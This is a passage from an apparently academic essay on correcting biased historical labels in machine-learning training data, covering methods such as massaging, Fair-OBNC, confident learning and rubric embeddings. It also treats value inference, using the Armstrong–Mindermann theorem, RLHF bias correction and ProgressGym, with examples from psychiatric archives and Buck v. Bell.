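and M is 125. Each group ends up with 375 people recorded as competent.

The examiners had judged everyone in group A correctly, so all 125 changes in that group are errors. Severe cases have the lowest scores, so the developer relabels as incompetent all 50 of the group's competent people with severe conditions, and 75 with mild ones. In group B, the developer picks 125 people to relabel as competent from the 275 with mild conditions whom the examiners recorded as incompetent. Since 225 of those 275 are really competent, about 102 of these changes are right and 23 are wrong. Massaging therefore raises the number of wrong labels in the archive from 250 to about 295.

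A model trained on the massaged archive would still make the right decisions, because most mild cases in both groups now have the label "competent" and most severe cases don't. But it would estimate that nobody in group A with a severe condition is competent, when one in ten is. Anyone who read the records directly would find 125 people wrongly declared incompetent.

A developer who knows that group A's labels are correct can leave them alone and change 250 labels in group B, which leaves about 90 wrong labels. But the developer can't tell from the archive which group's labels are correct, or whether the groups should have equal rates.

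Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, object that existing techniques try to remove the whole difference between groups, even if another attribute, such as education, explains part of it. Suppose group B had 200 mild cases and 800 severe ones, and its examiners made no mistakes. They would find 180 + 80 = 260 people competent, and massaging would change 120 correct labels in each group. A developer who compared mild cases only with mild cases and severe only with severe would find no gap and change nothing. But this comparison is only as reliable as the severity ratings, and if biased examiners had also made those, it would hide their bias.

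### Fair-OBNC

Newer methods look for labels that are probably wrong before they change any. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, adapt an earlier technique called ordering-based noise correction, or OBNC. The developer trains many models on the archive and lets them vote on each case. If v models vote and v_y of them agree with the recorded label, the margin is

(2v_y − v)/v

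If only 10 of 100 models agree with a label, its margin is −0.8. The original method flips the labels with the lowest margins, up to a number that the developer chooses. Fair-OBNC goes through the labels in the same order but flips one only if the change brings the groups' rates closer together. It stops when the rates are close enough, when it reaches a maximum number of changes, or when no remaining label has a low enough margin. The developer can also hide each person's group from the models.

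A label that strongly conflicts with the models' predictions can still be correct if the case is unusual. In the competence hearings, models without group membership as an input would give people with severe conditions a 7.5 per cent chance of being competent. If the developer ranks labels by these scores, the most suspicious labels are those of people with severe conditions whom the examiners found competent. Group A has 50 such people, and its rate of competence findings is too high, so Fair-OBNC would flip their correct labels first.

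Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the method on data about fraud in bank account applications. They shuffled the column recording whether applicants were under 50, so that age was unrelated to fraud, and then added errors only to the older group's labels. In one test, they marked 20 per cent of the honest older applicants as fraudulent. The table shows the results. The first row follows from the set-up, in which the groups are about equal in size and about 1 per cent of applicants are fraudulent.

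| Correction | Honest applicants aged 50 or over marked as fraudulent | Honest applicants under 50 marked as fraudulent | All labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | about 90% |
| OBNC | 16.9% | 19.0% | 81.3% |
| Massaging | 10.2% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| Fair-OBNC | 11.3% | 3.8% | 92.4% |

Massaging made the groups equal by moving half of the false fraud labels to younger people, and the total number of errors hardly changed. Fair-OBNC did better, but it also added false fraud labels to younger people who had been labelled correctly, and it removed the fraud label from 24 per cent of the fraudulent older applicants. The test conditions favoured both methods, because the shuffling ensured equal rates of fraud across the groups.

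Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then trained new models on the corrected data and had each flag the 1 per cent of applicants with the highest scores. The models trained on massaged data flagged only younger applicants. Massaging had relabeled the most suspicious-looking honest people in that group as fraudulent, so the new models gave people like them the highest scores. With Fair-OBNC, the models flagged the two groups at much more equal rates than without correction, but detected slightly less fraud. A method that resamples the records without changing any labels did about as well on fairness. The study has no tests of statistical significance.

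Unlike weights, these methods can produce answers that no examiner gave, but they are a poor way to reject a standard. In the hypothetical archive, 900 of the 1,000 files that mention a same-sex relationship carry a diagnosis of mental disorder. Suppose the archive also holds 1,000 other files, 300 of them with a diagnosis. Massaging would remove 300 diagnoses from the first group and add 300 to the second, leaving 600 in each. The developer wanted the archive to show that homosexuality is not an illness. Instead, it would show that homosexual patients are ill as often as other patients, whose diagnosis rate would have doubled from 30% to 60%.

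### The objection that changed labels are falsified data

Jiang and Nachum prefer weighting examples to changing their labels, partly for a legal reason. They warn that training on modified labels may be illegal because it can be interpreted as training on "falsified data", and cite Barocas and Selbst (2016), *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, without a page number.

That paper is about employment. In a statement to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst said that the paper explains how data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally and how such cases would fare under Title VII, the main federal statute. Its abstract describes a tension between two theories of antidiscrimination law. Anticlassification holds that the law should stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of race or sex.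 Antisubordination holds that the law should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups down, even if that requires paying attention to race or sex. The abstract does not mention falsified data.

This tension suggests a different objection to massaging, that the developer changes a person's label partly because of the person's group. But Jiang and Nachum's weights depend on the group too, so a court that objected to massaging for this reason could also object to the weights.

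Jiang and Nachum extend the warning to some methods that penalise unfairness during training. These methods don't alter the archive, but they are mathematically equivalent to training on a weighted set of changed labels. If training on changed labels counts as falsification, then whether a developer has falsified anything could depend on which of two equivalent formulas they write down.

Falsifying a record ordinarily means presenting an altered entry as the original. A developer who overwrites a diagnosis and passes the file on comes close to doing this, but can avoid it by keeping the original and documenting the change. The objection to treating people differently by group would still apply.

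### Removing records

A developer who doubts a label but doesn't know the right one can leave the record out of training. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, propose a way to choose which records to remove. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate model for each group, and use it to estimate each person's probability of a positive label. The developer makes each estimate with a model that did not train on that person's record.
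2. In each group, calculate the average estimate among people with positive labels and the average among people with negative labels.
3. Remove a negative label if the person's estimate is at least as high as the average for positives. Remove a positive label if the estimate is no higher than the average for negatives.

In group B of the competence hearings, the model estimates that mild cases have a 45 per cent chance of being labelled competent and severe cases a 5 per cent chance. The estimates average 41 per cent among people labelled competent and about 20 per cent among those labelled incompetent. Mild cases are above the first average and severe cases are below the second, so the developer removes all 275 people with mild conditions and "incompetent" labels, and all 25 with severe conditions and "competent" labels. A model trained on the rest will correctly classify mild cases as competent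 and severe cases as incompetent. This result doesn't depend on assuming that the groups have equal base rates.

The separate models are important. Suppose the developer instead uses one model for everybody, with each person's group as an input, and one pair of averages. The average estimate among people recorded as competent rises to 68 per cent because group A's mild cases score 90 per cent. Group B's mild cases, at 45 per cent, now fall well short of the threshold for removal. The developer removes 125 correctly labeled records and keeps all 250 wrongly labeled ones.

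Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation with 10,000 people, 30 per cent of them in a minority group. They mislabeled 40 per cent of the minority's true positives, 20 per cent of the majority's true negatives and 5 per cent of everyone else. The groups also had very different relationships between features and labels. A single model for both groups removed many of the minority's correct positive labels and left a higher share of missed positives in that group than random removal did. Separate models for each group found far more of the errors.

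They also tested the method on social media posts about young adults and older people. The suspect labels were answers to a single question, whether the post was hate speech, and the reference labels came from a measure with eight dimensions. Separate models found more of the disagreements between the two sets of labels than a single model did, with about the same share of false alarms. The eight-dimension measure is probably better than one question, but it is still a human judgment about what counts as hate.

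The method's guarantees apply only if errors within a group depend on the true label alone. Li and colleagues leave errors that depend on other features to future research. If examiners find everyone in group B who has a mild condition and has refused treatment incompetent, the group's model gives those people a zero probability of being competent. The developer then keeps all their labels because they look certain.

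Even when the method works, it also deletes correct records of people who are exceptions to a rule. The developer would delete 400 records across the two groups, of which 225 have wrong labels. The other 175 include every person whom the examiners correctly found competent despite a severe condition. The model would learn that a severe condition always makes someone incompetent, which is a harsher rule than the examiners followed. A value learner could then wrongly infer that the examiners held this view.

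Deleting a whole category of cases loses more information. Suppose 1,000 files mention a same-sex relationship, and 900 of them contain a diagnosis. If a developer deletes those 900, a model trained on the rest would give homosexual patients no chance of any mental disorder, although some of the 900 may have had depression or schizophrenia. If the developer deletes all 1,000, the model would base its predictions about such patients on what it learned from other patients' files. It might well give the modern answer, but the archive would no longer show that psychiatrists once held a different view and abandoned it. A value learner could not use that episode to recognise a similar mistake in another diagnosis.

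### Leaving out features

Another approach keeps every record and label but withholds some features from the model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible can be bad when labels are biased.

Their main example is using arrests as a proxy for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where it takes fewer offences to reach that number. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer crimes than the other and will commit fewer in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of crime less accurate.

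Let W be the feature in question and X the other features, with Y the recorded label and Y* the true one. When the prediction is linear in W, leaving W out makes predictions of the truth more accurate if

E[Cov(Y, W | X)] and E[Cov(Y*, W | X)] have opposite signs

or if the quantity for the truth is zero and W changes the predictions at all. Covariance, or Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The developer can estimate the quantity for the recorded label from the archive. Estimating the one for the truth requires true labels or an assumption about them.

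Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a privacy-protected version of the health data from Obermeyer and colleagues. One model predicted cost from 150 features, including past spending and demographics. Another used only the 128 that described current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the care programme, the model with fewer features found more of the patients with high needs, and more Black patients. In a second test, on 25,918 felony arrests, they simulated offending because they had no data on it. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved or harmed the predictions depending on how they assumed neighbourhood was connected with crime.

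### Rubric embeddings

A feature such as the writer's sex or race is harder to leave out of a text than out of a table. Developers often convert text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and no single number stands for sex or race. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested an alternative on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy.

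Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, though they acknowledge that the scores may contain errors or bias. They then created biased labels by raising each man's score by a random amount that averaged b points and lowering each woman's in the same way. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so at the highest setting men gained an average of 5 points on women, a large advantage given that most of the original scores were between 10 and 17.

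Isley and colleagues first trained models on ordinary embeddings of the applicants' résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. They left out the gender field, but a model given one man's application and one woman's could still tell which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. As b rose, the share of women among the 20 per cent of applicants with the highest predicted scores fell, and it was effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the top 20 per cent also fell, because less qualified men had replaced better qualified women.

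To measure the bias directly, the researchers had language models rewrite each application as if it came from a man and as if it came from a woman, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The average difference between the two predictions should be

(difference without added bias) + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

Without added bias, the difference was −0.67 points, a slight disadvantage for men, and the change in probability was 0.912. At the highest setting, the formula gives −0.67 + 5 × 0.912, or about 3.9 points in favour of men. The measured differences matched the formula almost perfectly.

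Even after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral wording, a model could still tell a man's application from a woman's 81.2 per cent of the time. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application was more effective, but it penalised women who deserved their scores. The slight disadvantage for men that it corrected seems to have come from information about academic performance that the embeddings missed.

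The alternative, which Isley and colleagues call a rubric embedding, contains only features that experts consider relevant. They worked with the admissions staff to list 396 features, including 14 measures of essay quality, 8 of work history, 39 of the letters and 335 of academic record, such as the grade in microeconomics. Language models scored every application on each feature. Models trained on these scores showed almost no bias at any level of b, and they selected the most balanced and most qualified groups of applicants of all the methods tested. A model given both the rubric and the ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels better and the true scores worse, as one would expect from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' argument.

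The test favored the rubric. The officers whose scores served as the truth also helped choose the features, so a model using those features was likely to come close to their scores. If the officers gave too much weight to famous universities, the rubric could do the same and be scored as accurate. The artificial bias also depended only on gender. In practice, as Isley and colleagues point out, biased labels can distort the weight of a legitimate feature. If women do more public service and officers mark women down, a model may learn to undervalue public service.

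The same technique would give different results on old diagnoses depending on who wrote the rubric. Admissions staff in 2026 don't consider gender relevant to merit, so they leave it out. A psychiatrist at St. Elizabeths in 1950 would have included same-sex desire. The rubric corrects the archive because the people who wrote it hold a modern standard that they didn't learn from the archive.

Hiding a feature doesn't change the labels either. In the archive where 900 of 1,000 homosexual patients and 300 of 1,000 others have a diagnosis, a model trained without sexuality, or anything associated with it, will give everyone a 60 per cent chance of a disorder. That estimate exaggerates illness in the whole population because the old judgment is still in the labels.

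### Asking new judges

A developer can also ask people today to relabel the old cases, but the labels can depend on whether those people report facts or judge the whole case. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues described at the start, answers from people asked only for facts led to more apparent rule violations than answers from people asked whether an item broke the rule.

The gap was widest in disputed cases. Balagopalan and colleagues called an item contentious if at least 20 per cent of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. For the school meals, the two questions gave significantly different results on 38 per cent of all items and 63 per cent of contentious ones. The researchers also checked other explanations and found that it made no significant difference whether workers judged the rule before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule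 or complying with it.

The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items that people had judged directly against the rule. The models trained on the factual labels judged more harshly than people did. Training on those labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data would have. For online comments, using labels from people who had judged the comments against the rule improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1.

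So a developer can't simply apply today's rule to the old facts. Suppose someone counts as ill under a modern rule if their file contains any of three signs, such as lasting distress or inability to work. A program could relabel old files by searching for these signs. But clinicians who read the same files and judged each patient as a whole might find fewer people ill, as the workers in the experiment found fewer violations. Nobody has shown that clinicians behave like online workers, and they might differ less from the program or even find more people ill. The two procedures can give different labels, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which is correct, so a developer still has to choose between them.

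Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias, instead of copying historical decisions. This is expensive. They paid about $23,800 before tax for labels on 8,000 images and comments, none of which required specialist knowledge. A psychiatric file takes much longer to read and needs a qualified reader. Anyone rejudging the file also depends on what the first doctor chose to write down, whereas the workers in the experiment could see the meal or the dog themselves.

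### One file treated in four ways

The cinema file from St. Elizabeths contains an arrest for masturbating in public and two diagnoses, "Homosexuality" and "Narcissism". Suppose a developer has labeled it a case of mental disorder in a data set.

Massaging might never change the man's label, because it changes borderline cases first and a model trained on the hospital's records would probably score him as a clear case of disorder. To be sure of changing his label, the developer would need an explicit rule, such as "remove every diagnosis of homosexuality", and would then have to decide what to do about "Narcissism". If the data set has only one yes-or-no label for disorder, changing it to "no" also removes the narcissism diagnosis, which has a modern successor. But the label won't reflect the correction if it stays at "yes".

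Decoupled confident learning would probably keep the file too, since the label is typical for homosexual patients in that archive. If a developer deletes the file by hand, the system won't learn from it to label the man as ill, but it also loses an example of a court sending someone to a mental hospital for a minor offence, which people may want it to recognise as wrong.

If the developer hides every reference to homosexuality, the label remains and the model has to predict it from the rest of the record. The most prominent remaining fact is the arrest for masturbating in a cinema, so the model may learn to treat that act as a sign of mental illness. Few psychiatrists would accept that now, and the hospital's doctors may not have believed it either. A rubric of modern symptoms would avoid this mistake, but most of its entries would be blank if the doctors never asked about those symptoms.

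A clinician reading the file today would reject the diagnosis of homosexuality without further evidence. They might decline to judge the diagnosis of narcissism, because it depends on the impressions of a doctor who took the man's desires as a symptom. "Cannot tell" is probably the most accurate label for the narcissism diagnosis, but a data set that allows only two labels can't include it.

### Keeping the original label and the correction

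Developers lose less if they add a correction to the record without overwriting the original. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, comes close to this. It asks the people who document a data set to state who chose the labels and how they produced them, to point out labels at high risk of bias, and to describe any attempt to reduce that bias. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the exact question that labelers answered. A record of the cinema case that followed this advice might look like this:

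| Entry | Original | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Homosexuality", "Narcissism" | Homosexuality: not a disorder. Narcissism: cannot tell |
| Date | Unknown, probably between 1922 and 1961 | Date of the review |
| Standard | Psychiatric practice at St. Elizabeths | Current psychiatric manual |
| Source of the label | Hospital psychiatrist who examined the man | Clinician who read the file |
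| Question answered | What is wrong with this patient? | Does this file show a disorder by current criteria? |
| Reason for the change | | Psychiatrists rejected the standard; the evidence on narcissism is inadequate |

The missing date is a difficulty, but the range given by Karpman's years at the hospital places the diagnosis before the American Psychiatric Association's vote in 1973.

If a developer keeps both the original and corrected labels, a later reviewer can reverse a bad correction. In the massaged competence hearings, about 148 of the 250 changes turned a correct label into a wrong one. If the developer had overwritten the originals, nobody could find those people again without reopening the cases. Keeping both also lets a historian use the original labels to study what psychiatrists believed, while a developer trains a system on the corrected ones.

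Labels have to keep their dates and standards during training. Suppose a developer reviews all 1,000 files that mention a same-sex relationship, adds the correction "no disorder" to each, and trains a model on the original and corrected labels together. The training data then contains 900 labels of "disorder" and 1,100 of "no disorder". Without the dates, the model will give such a patient a 45 per cent chance of being ill, which matches neither the old standard nor the new one. With the date as a feature, it can learn that the rate of "disorder" labels was 90 per cent under the old standard and is zero under the current one.

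Even then, a system may apply the wrong standard, as the language models tested on Chinese civil judgments often did. A developer who keeps both labels therefore has to test whether the system applies the right standard to questions about the past, and specify which standard it should follow for current decisions.

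## When a correction is justified

Keeping the original label beside the correction makes mistakes reversible, but a developer still has to decide when to write a correction at all. The argument for correcting a label rests on five premises:

1. The decision-maker was aiming at a target, such as guilt or illness.
2. The record misses that target systematically.
3. The evidence for this doesn't depend on anyone's wish for a different result.
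4. The correction removes more error than it adds.
5. The target is what the learner should learn.

The first two premises distinguish a mistake from a disagreement. The third rules out changing labels just because the developer dislikes them. Massaging the competence hearings did not satisfy the fourth premise, because it left more wrong labels than before. Most fairness research assumes the fifth, since a hospital looking for sick patients wants its model to learn who is sick. But a value learner has to learn what people value, and a label that correctly records guilt or illness may not help with that.

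### Four test cases

Suppose juries convicted 100 people of robbery solely on one police officer's testimony. Phone records later show that he was nowhere near the robberies he claimed to have seen. The juries were trying to determine who was guilty, and his false testimony misled them each time. The phone records are independent evidence because they would persuade even a prosecutor who hoped the convictions would stand.

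Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the new label. The perjury shows that the evidence was worthless, but not that the defendants were innocent. If 40 of them were, changing every label to "innocent" would remove 40 errors and add 60, while changing every label to "guilt not proved" would add none. The fifth premise also holds, because people still think robbery is wrong, so changing the labels to "guilt not proved" is justified.

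Drapetomania, Cartwright's 1851 diagnosis for enslaved people who ran away, is harder to classify. The second premise fails if the target is his own definition, because the people diagnosed did run away. But if the target is illness in general, the diagnoses were wrong, and there is independent evidence of this. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted pointed out in the 1850s that white indentured servants also ran away, and people who reached free territory no longer wanted to flee.

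A developer could therefore change the label to "not ill". But the fifth premise fails, because a value learner has something more important to learn from these cases than whether the people were ill. The corrected record would describe a healthy person who ran away from a master. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, American officials sent healthy people back to slavery. A system that also learned from those decisions could infer that running away was a crime instead of a disease.

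In the third case, a court in 1950 convicts a man of sodomy. He did what he was charged with, and the judge applied the statute correctly. The verdict matched its target, so the second premise is false.

If the developer says the real target was whether the act was wrong, the first premise fails, because the judge had to decide only whether the man had broken the law. Perhaps the legislators who passed the statute were trying to judge whether the act was wrong, but the developer would then need evidence that they judged incorrectly, and no phone record could provide it. If the only evidence is that people today don't consider the act wrong, the third premise fails, because the developer is relying on the same judgment that the correction would put into the archive. Changing this label would replace one value with another. That may be the right thing to do, but the developer has to justify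 it by explaining why the new value is better, not by claiming that the judge made a mistake.

The fourth case combines a factual mistake with a rejected value. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a Virginia law that let the state sterilize inmates of its institutions whom officials considered hereditarily unfit. Virginia had committed Carrie Buck to one of these institutions at 17 as "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that three generations of imbeciles were enough, meaning Buck, her mother and her baby daughter. Historians later found that Buck and her daughter had both done normal work at school, and that Buck's lawyer was a former director of the institution who barely contested the case.

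The first four premises hold for the finding that Buck was feeble-minded. But the Court also decided that a state may sterilize people who really are feeble-minded, and correcting the finding doesn't change that decision. A value learner could conclude that Virginia's only mistake was sterilizing the wrong woman. The fifth premise fails because people who now reject the ruling don't want a system to get better at identifying whom to sterilize.

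### What the old judges would have decided with true beliefs

The strongest reply is that a developer can correct a label without imposing a modern value, by asking what the old judges would have decided if they had held true beliefs. The corrected label is then the decision that the judges' own values supported.

De Font-Reaulx offers a way to make this precise. He argues that people value many things only as means to something else. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome o is then its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its expected effect on other outcomes that the person cares about:

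V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen.

Suppose a judge gives sterilization a value of −10 for its own sake, because it harms the woman. The judge gives −100 to the birth of a child who will need lifelong public care, and zero to there being no such child. If the judge believes that this woman has a 50 per cent chance of having such a child, sterilization prevents an expected loss of 50:

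V = −10 + 50 = 40

The judge upholds the order. If the true chance is 3 per cent, the calculation becomes

V = −10 + 3 = −7

and the judge should strike it down. The developer has changed only a belief about heredity, for which there is independent evidence, and the judge's own values have produced the modern result.

The same approach could work for some diagnoses of homosexuality at St. Elizabeths. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported an experiment in which experts read personality tests from 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men without knowing which was which. The experts rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. A psychiatrist who diagnosed homosexuality as an illness only because he believed it went with maladjustment would have had to give up the diagnosis.

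True beliefs may not be enough in the sodomy case, since nobody was mistaken about what the man did. A developer could appeal instead to the legislators' deeper principles. Perhaps they believed that the state should leave harmless private conduct alone, and never noticed that the statute conflicted with this. Philosophers use John Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" for the process of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

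### Steering the idealized judge

The result depends on choices that the archive doesn't settle. In the calculation above, sterilization had a value of −10 in itself. Suppose instead that the judge thinks some people should not be parents, whatever their children are like, and gives sterilization a value of +5. With the true belief about heredity, the total is 5 + 3 = 8, and the judge still upholds the order. This judge and the earlier one would have ruled the same way in 1927.

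The reasons Holmes gave for his ruling don't settle the matter either. He compared sterilization with compulsory vaccination, which suggests that he wanted to prevent a harm and might have changed his mind had he known more about heredity. But he also argued that a state that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask others for smaller sacrifices. A developer who treats this second argument as Holmes's deeper principle could correct every belief he held about heredity and still conclude that he would uphold the law.

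Appeals to deeper principles can also support either changing an old judgment or keeping it. A legislator who notices that punishing sodomy conflicts with the principle of tolerating harmless private conduct could repeal the statute or decide that the principle has an exception. A developer might look for the legislator's meta-preferences about how to resolve such conflicts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that meta-preferences are themselves values, so people disagree about them too.

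### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A developer might hope that enough records would reveal which values a judge really had. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't do this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those rewards into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's complete behavior, an observer needs a pair for which

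p(R) = π

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce π. Three simple explanations therefore fit a judge who convicts every man charged with sodomy:

| What the judge wants | How the judge chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | Always takes the best action | Convicts |
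| Acquittals | Always takes the worst action | Convicts |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Convicts |

More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The judge's written opinions are also behavior, so they can't help either.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can reverse any sensible account of the judge, so that the judge wants the opposite of everything and pursues it in the opposite way. The reversed account predicts the same behavior, and its program is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

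They also argue that sensible explanations are more complicated than the ones in the table, because they must include details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. They support this part with examples instead of a proof. Guessing wrong could have severe consequences. Without assumptions about the person's rationality, anything a system does will, for some reward function, lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice would.

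People do manage to interpret one another, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. Nobody can infer these from the behavior itself. The modest assumption that judges usually mean the reasons they give rules out the judge who secretly wants acquittals. Similarly, the perjury case seems easy because almost everyone assumes that juries don't want to convict innocent people.

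The assumptions are least reliable in the disputed cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and research in which the order of questions affected the values people reported. They infer that any division of someone's behavior into values and mistakes contains information about the culture of whoever makes it. If a developer in 2026 reconstructs what Holmes would have decided with true beliefs, the result will partly reflect what seems reasonable in 2026.

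### Reinterpreting choices only where experiments show a bias

One way to limit this is to reinterpret people's choices only where there is separate evidence that they make mistakes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method assumes that someone prefers the first answer with probability

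logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the true values of the two answers to that person and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If the first answer is better by one unit, a β of 1 gives it a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. A β of 0.1 gives it 52 per cent, so the choice is almost uninformative.

Developers usually use the same β for every choice. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

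β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

k sets how sharply β falls as the probability of bias rises, and θ sets the point at which it falls. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 10 per cent probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent probability gets 0.02.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to expose known biases. In one example, people read about Linda, a former activist, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two data sets, the original model gave the right answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on the simulated choices lowered this to about 2 per cent, while training with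 the correction raised it to 67.6 per cent.

The correction worked only for biases the language model could detect. It raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the model detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for each of the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

Horter and colleagues recognize that claiming to know what people really prefer risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This satisfies the third premise well, because the evidence of error exists before anyone looks at the particular choice. They left out the questions about stereotyping, which they class as a social rather than a cognitive bias, so they did not test the method on the kind of bias that matters most in old diagnoses.

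The same rule could still apply to some social biases. The race-blind studies of schizophrenia diagnoses are experimental evidence of error and could justify giving less weight to some diagnoses of Black patients. No such experiment could show an error in the sodomy conviction, because the judge would reach the same verdict however carefully he considered the case.

### ProgressGym and the assumption that later is better

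A developer who is replacing a value instead of correcting a mistake could justify the change by arguing that people have learned better since, so later moral judgments are better than earlier ones. Methods for handling drift also treat the newest period as correct, but only because their purpose is to predict it.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a set of tests for learning systems. They worry that AI systems trained on present values will entrench present moral errors, and they want systems to learn from history how morality improves. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. They used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to represent the people of the time.

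A model's values are measured by asking it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews, and summarizing the answers as 19 numbers. One of these numbers records how much weight the model gives to group loyalty. Two models have similar values if their lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction.

In the first of three tasks, PG-Follow, a system learns from the preferences of each century's model in turn and has to match that century's values. In PG-Predict, it has to predict the values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the system also influences the model that stands in for people, and the score depends on how close that model's values come to those of later centuries.

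Qiu and colleagues compared systems that follow the latest preferences with systems that extrapolate. If one century's model rejects an answer and the next century's model prefers it, the simplest extrapolation predicts an even stronger preference in the following century. The table shows the best score for each approach.

| Task | Perfect score | Best score from following | Best score from extrapolating |
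|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Extrapolating made little difference to the best scores, and following did slightly better even on the prediction task. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and ran these tests only on the smaller models.

The scoring formula for the last two tasks assumes that later is better. For each century, it takes the highest similarity between the system and that century or any later one, and then adds up these figures. Suppose there were only three centuries, and a system's similarities to them were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in chronological order. Its score would be

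0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0

If the similarities were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the score would be

0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7

The second system does no better on average, but it is closest to the last century, which counts three times.

Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it makes no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. It doesn't assume which values will come later, but it does assume that later values are better. If someone loaded the centuries in reverse order, the same formula would reward a return to 13th-century values. The approach uses later values as a substitute for moral truth, and the latest values available are today's. A system that gave the 21st-century model's answers at every step would get a perfect score on PG-Predict, although the project's purpose is to avoid entrenching the errors of the present.

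*Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress as doing better by a fixed moral objective with the same resources, without reference to dates. Someone still has to choose the objective, which the paper deliberately leaves open. *The Specification Trap* points out that even if moral truths exist, as moral realism holds, this provides no method for inferring the correct values from data about behavior.

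### Models trained only on dated text

ProgressGym's historical models may also be more modern than their labels suggest. Qiu and colleagues started with Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and used another modern language model to clean the old documents and translate older English into modern English. In one sample, they ask the larger 13th-century model about the relation between God and the King. Its answer, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval person.

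On some groups of questions, such as those about moral foundations, the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been relatively stable, but they acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The models' shared modern starting point could also explain the similarity. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood (2025) found a related problem. Modern models with extra training on period text could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell their output from genuine historical writing.

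Several newer projects avoid this by training only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps and other modern additions. Developers usually teach models to answer questions with examples written by modern people or AI systems, so the researchers required every example answer to use only words from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". The finished model assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, as expected if little later information had leaked in.

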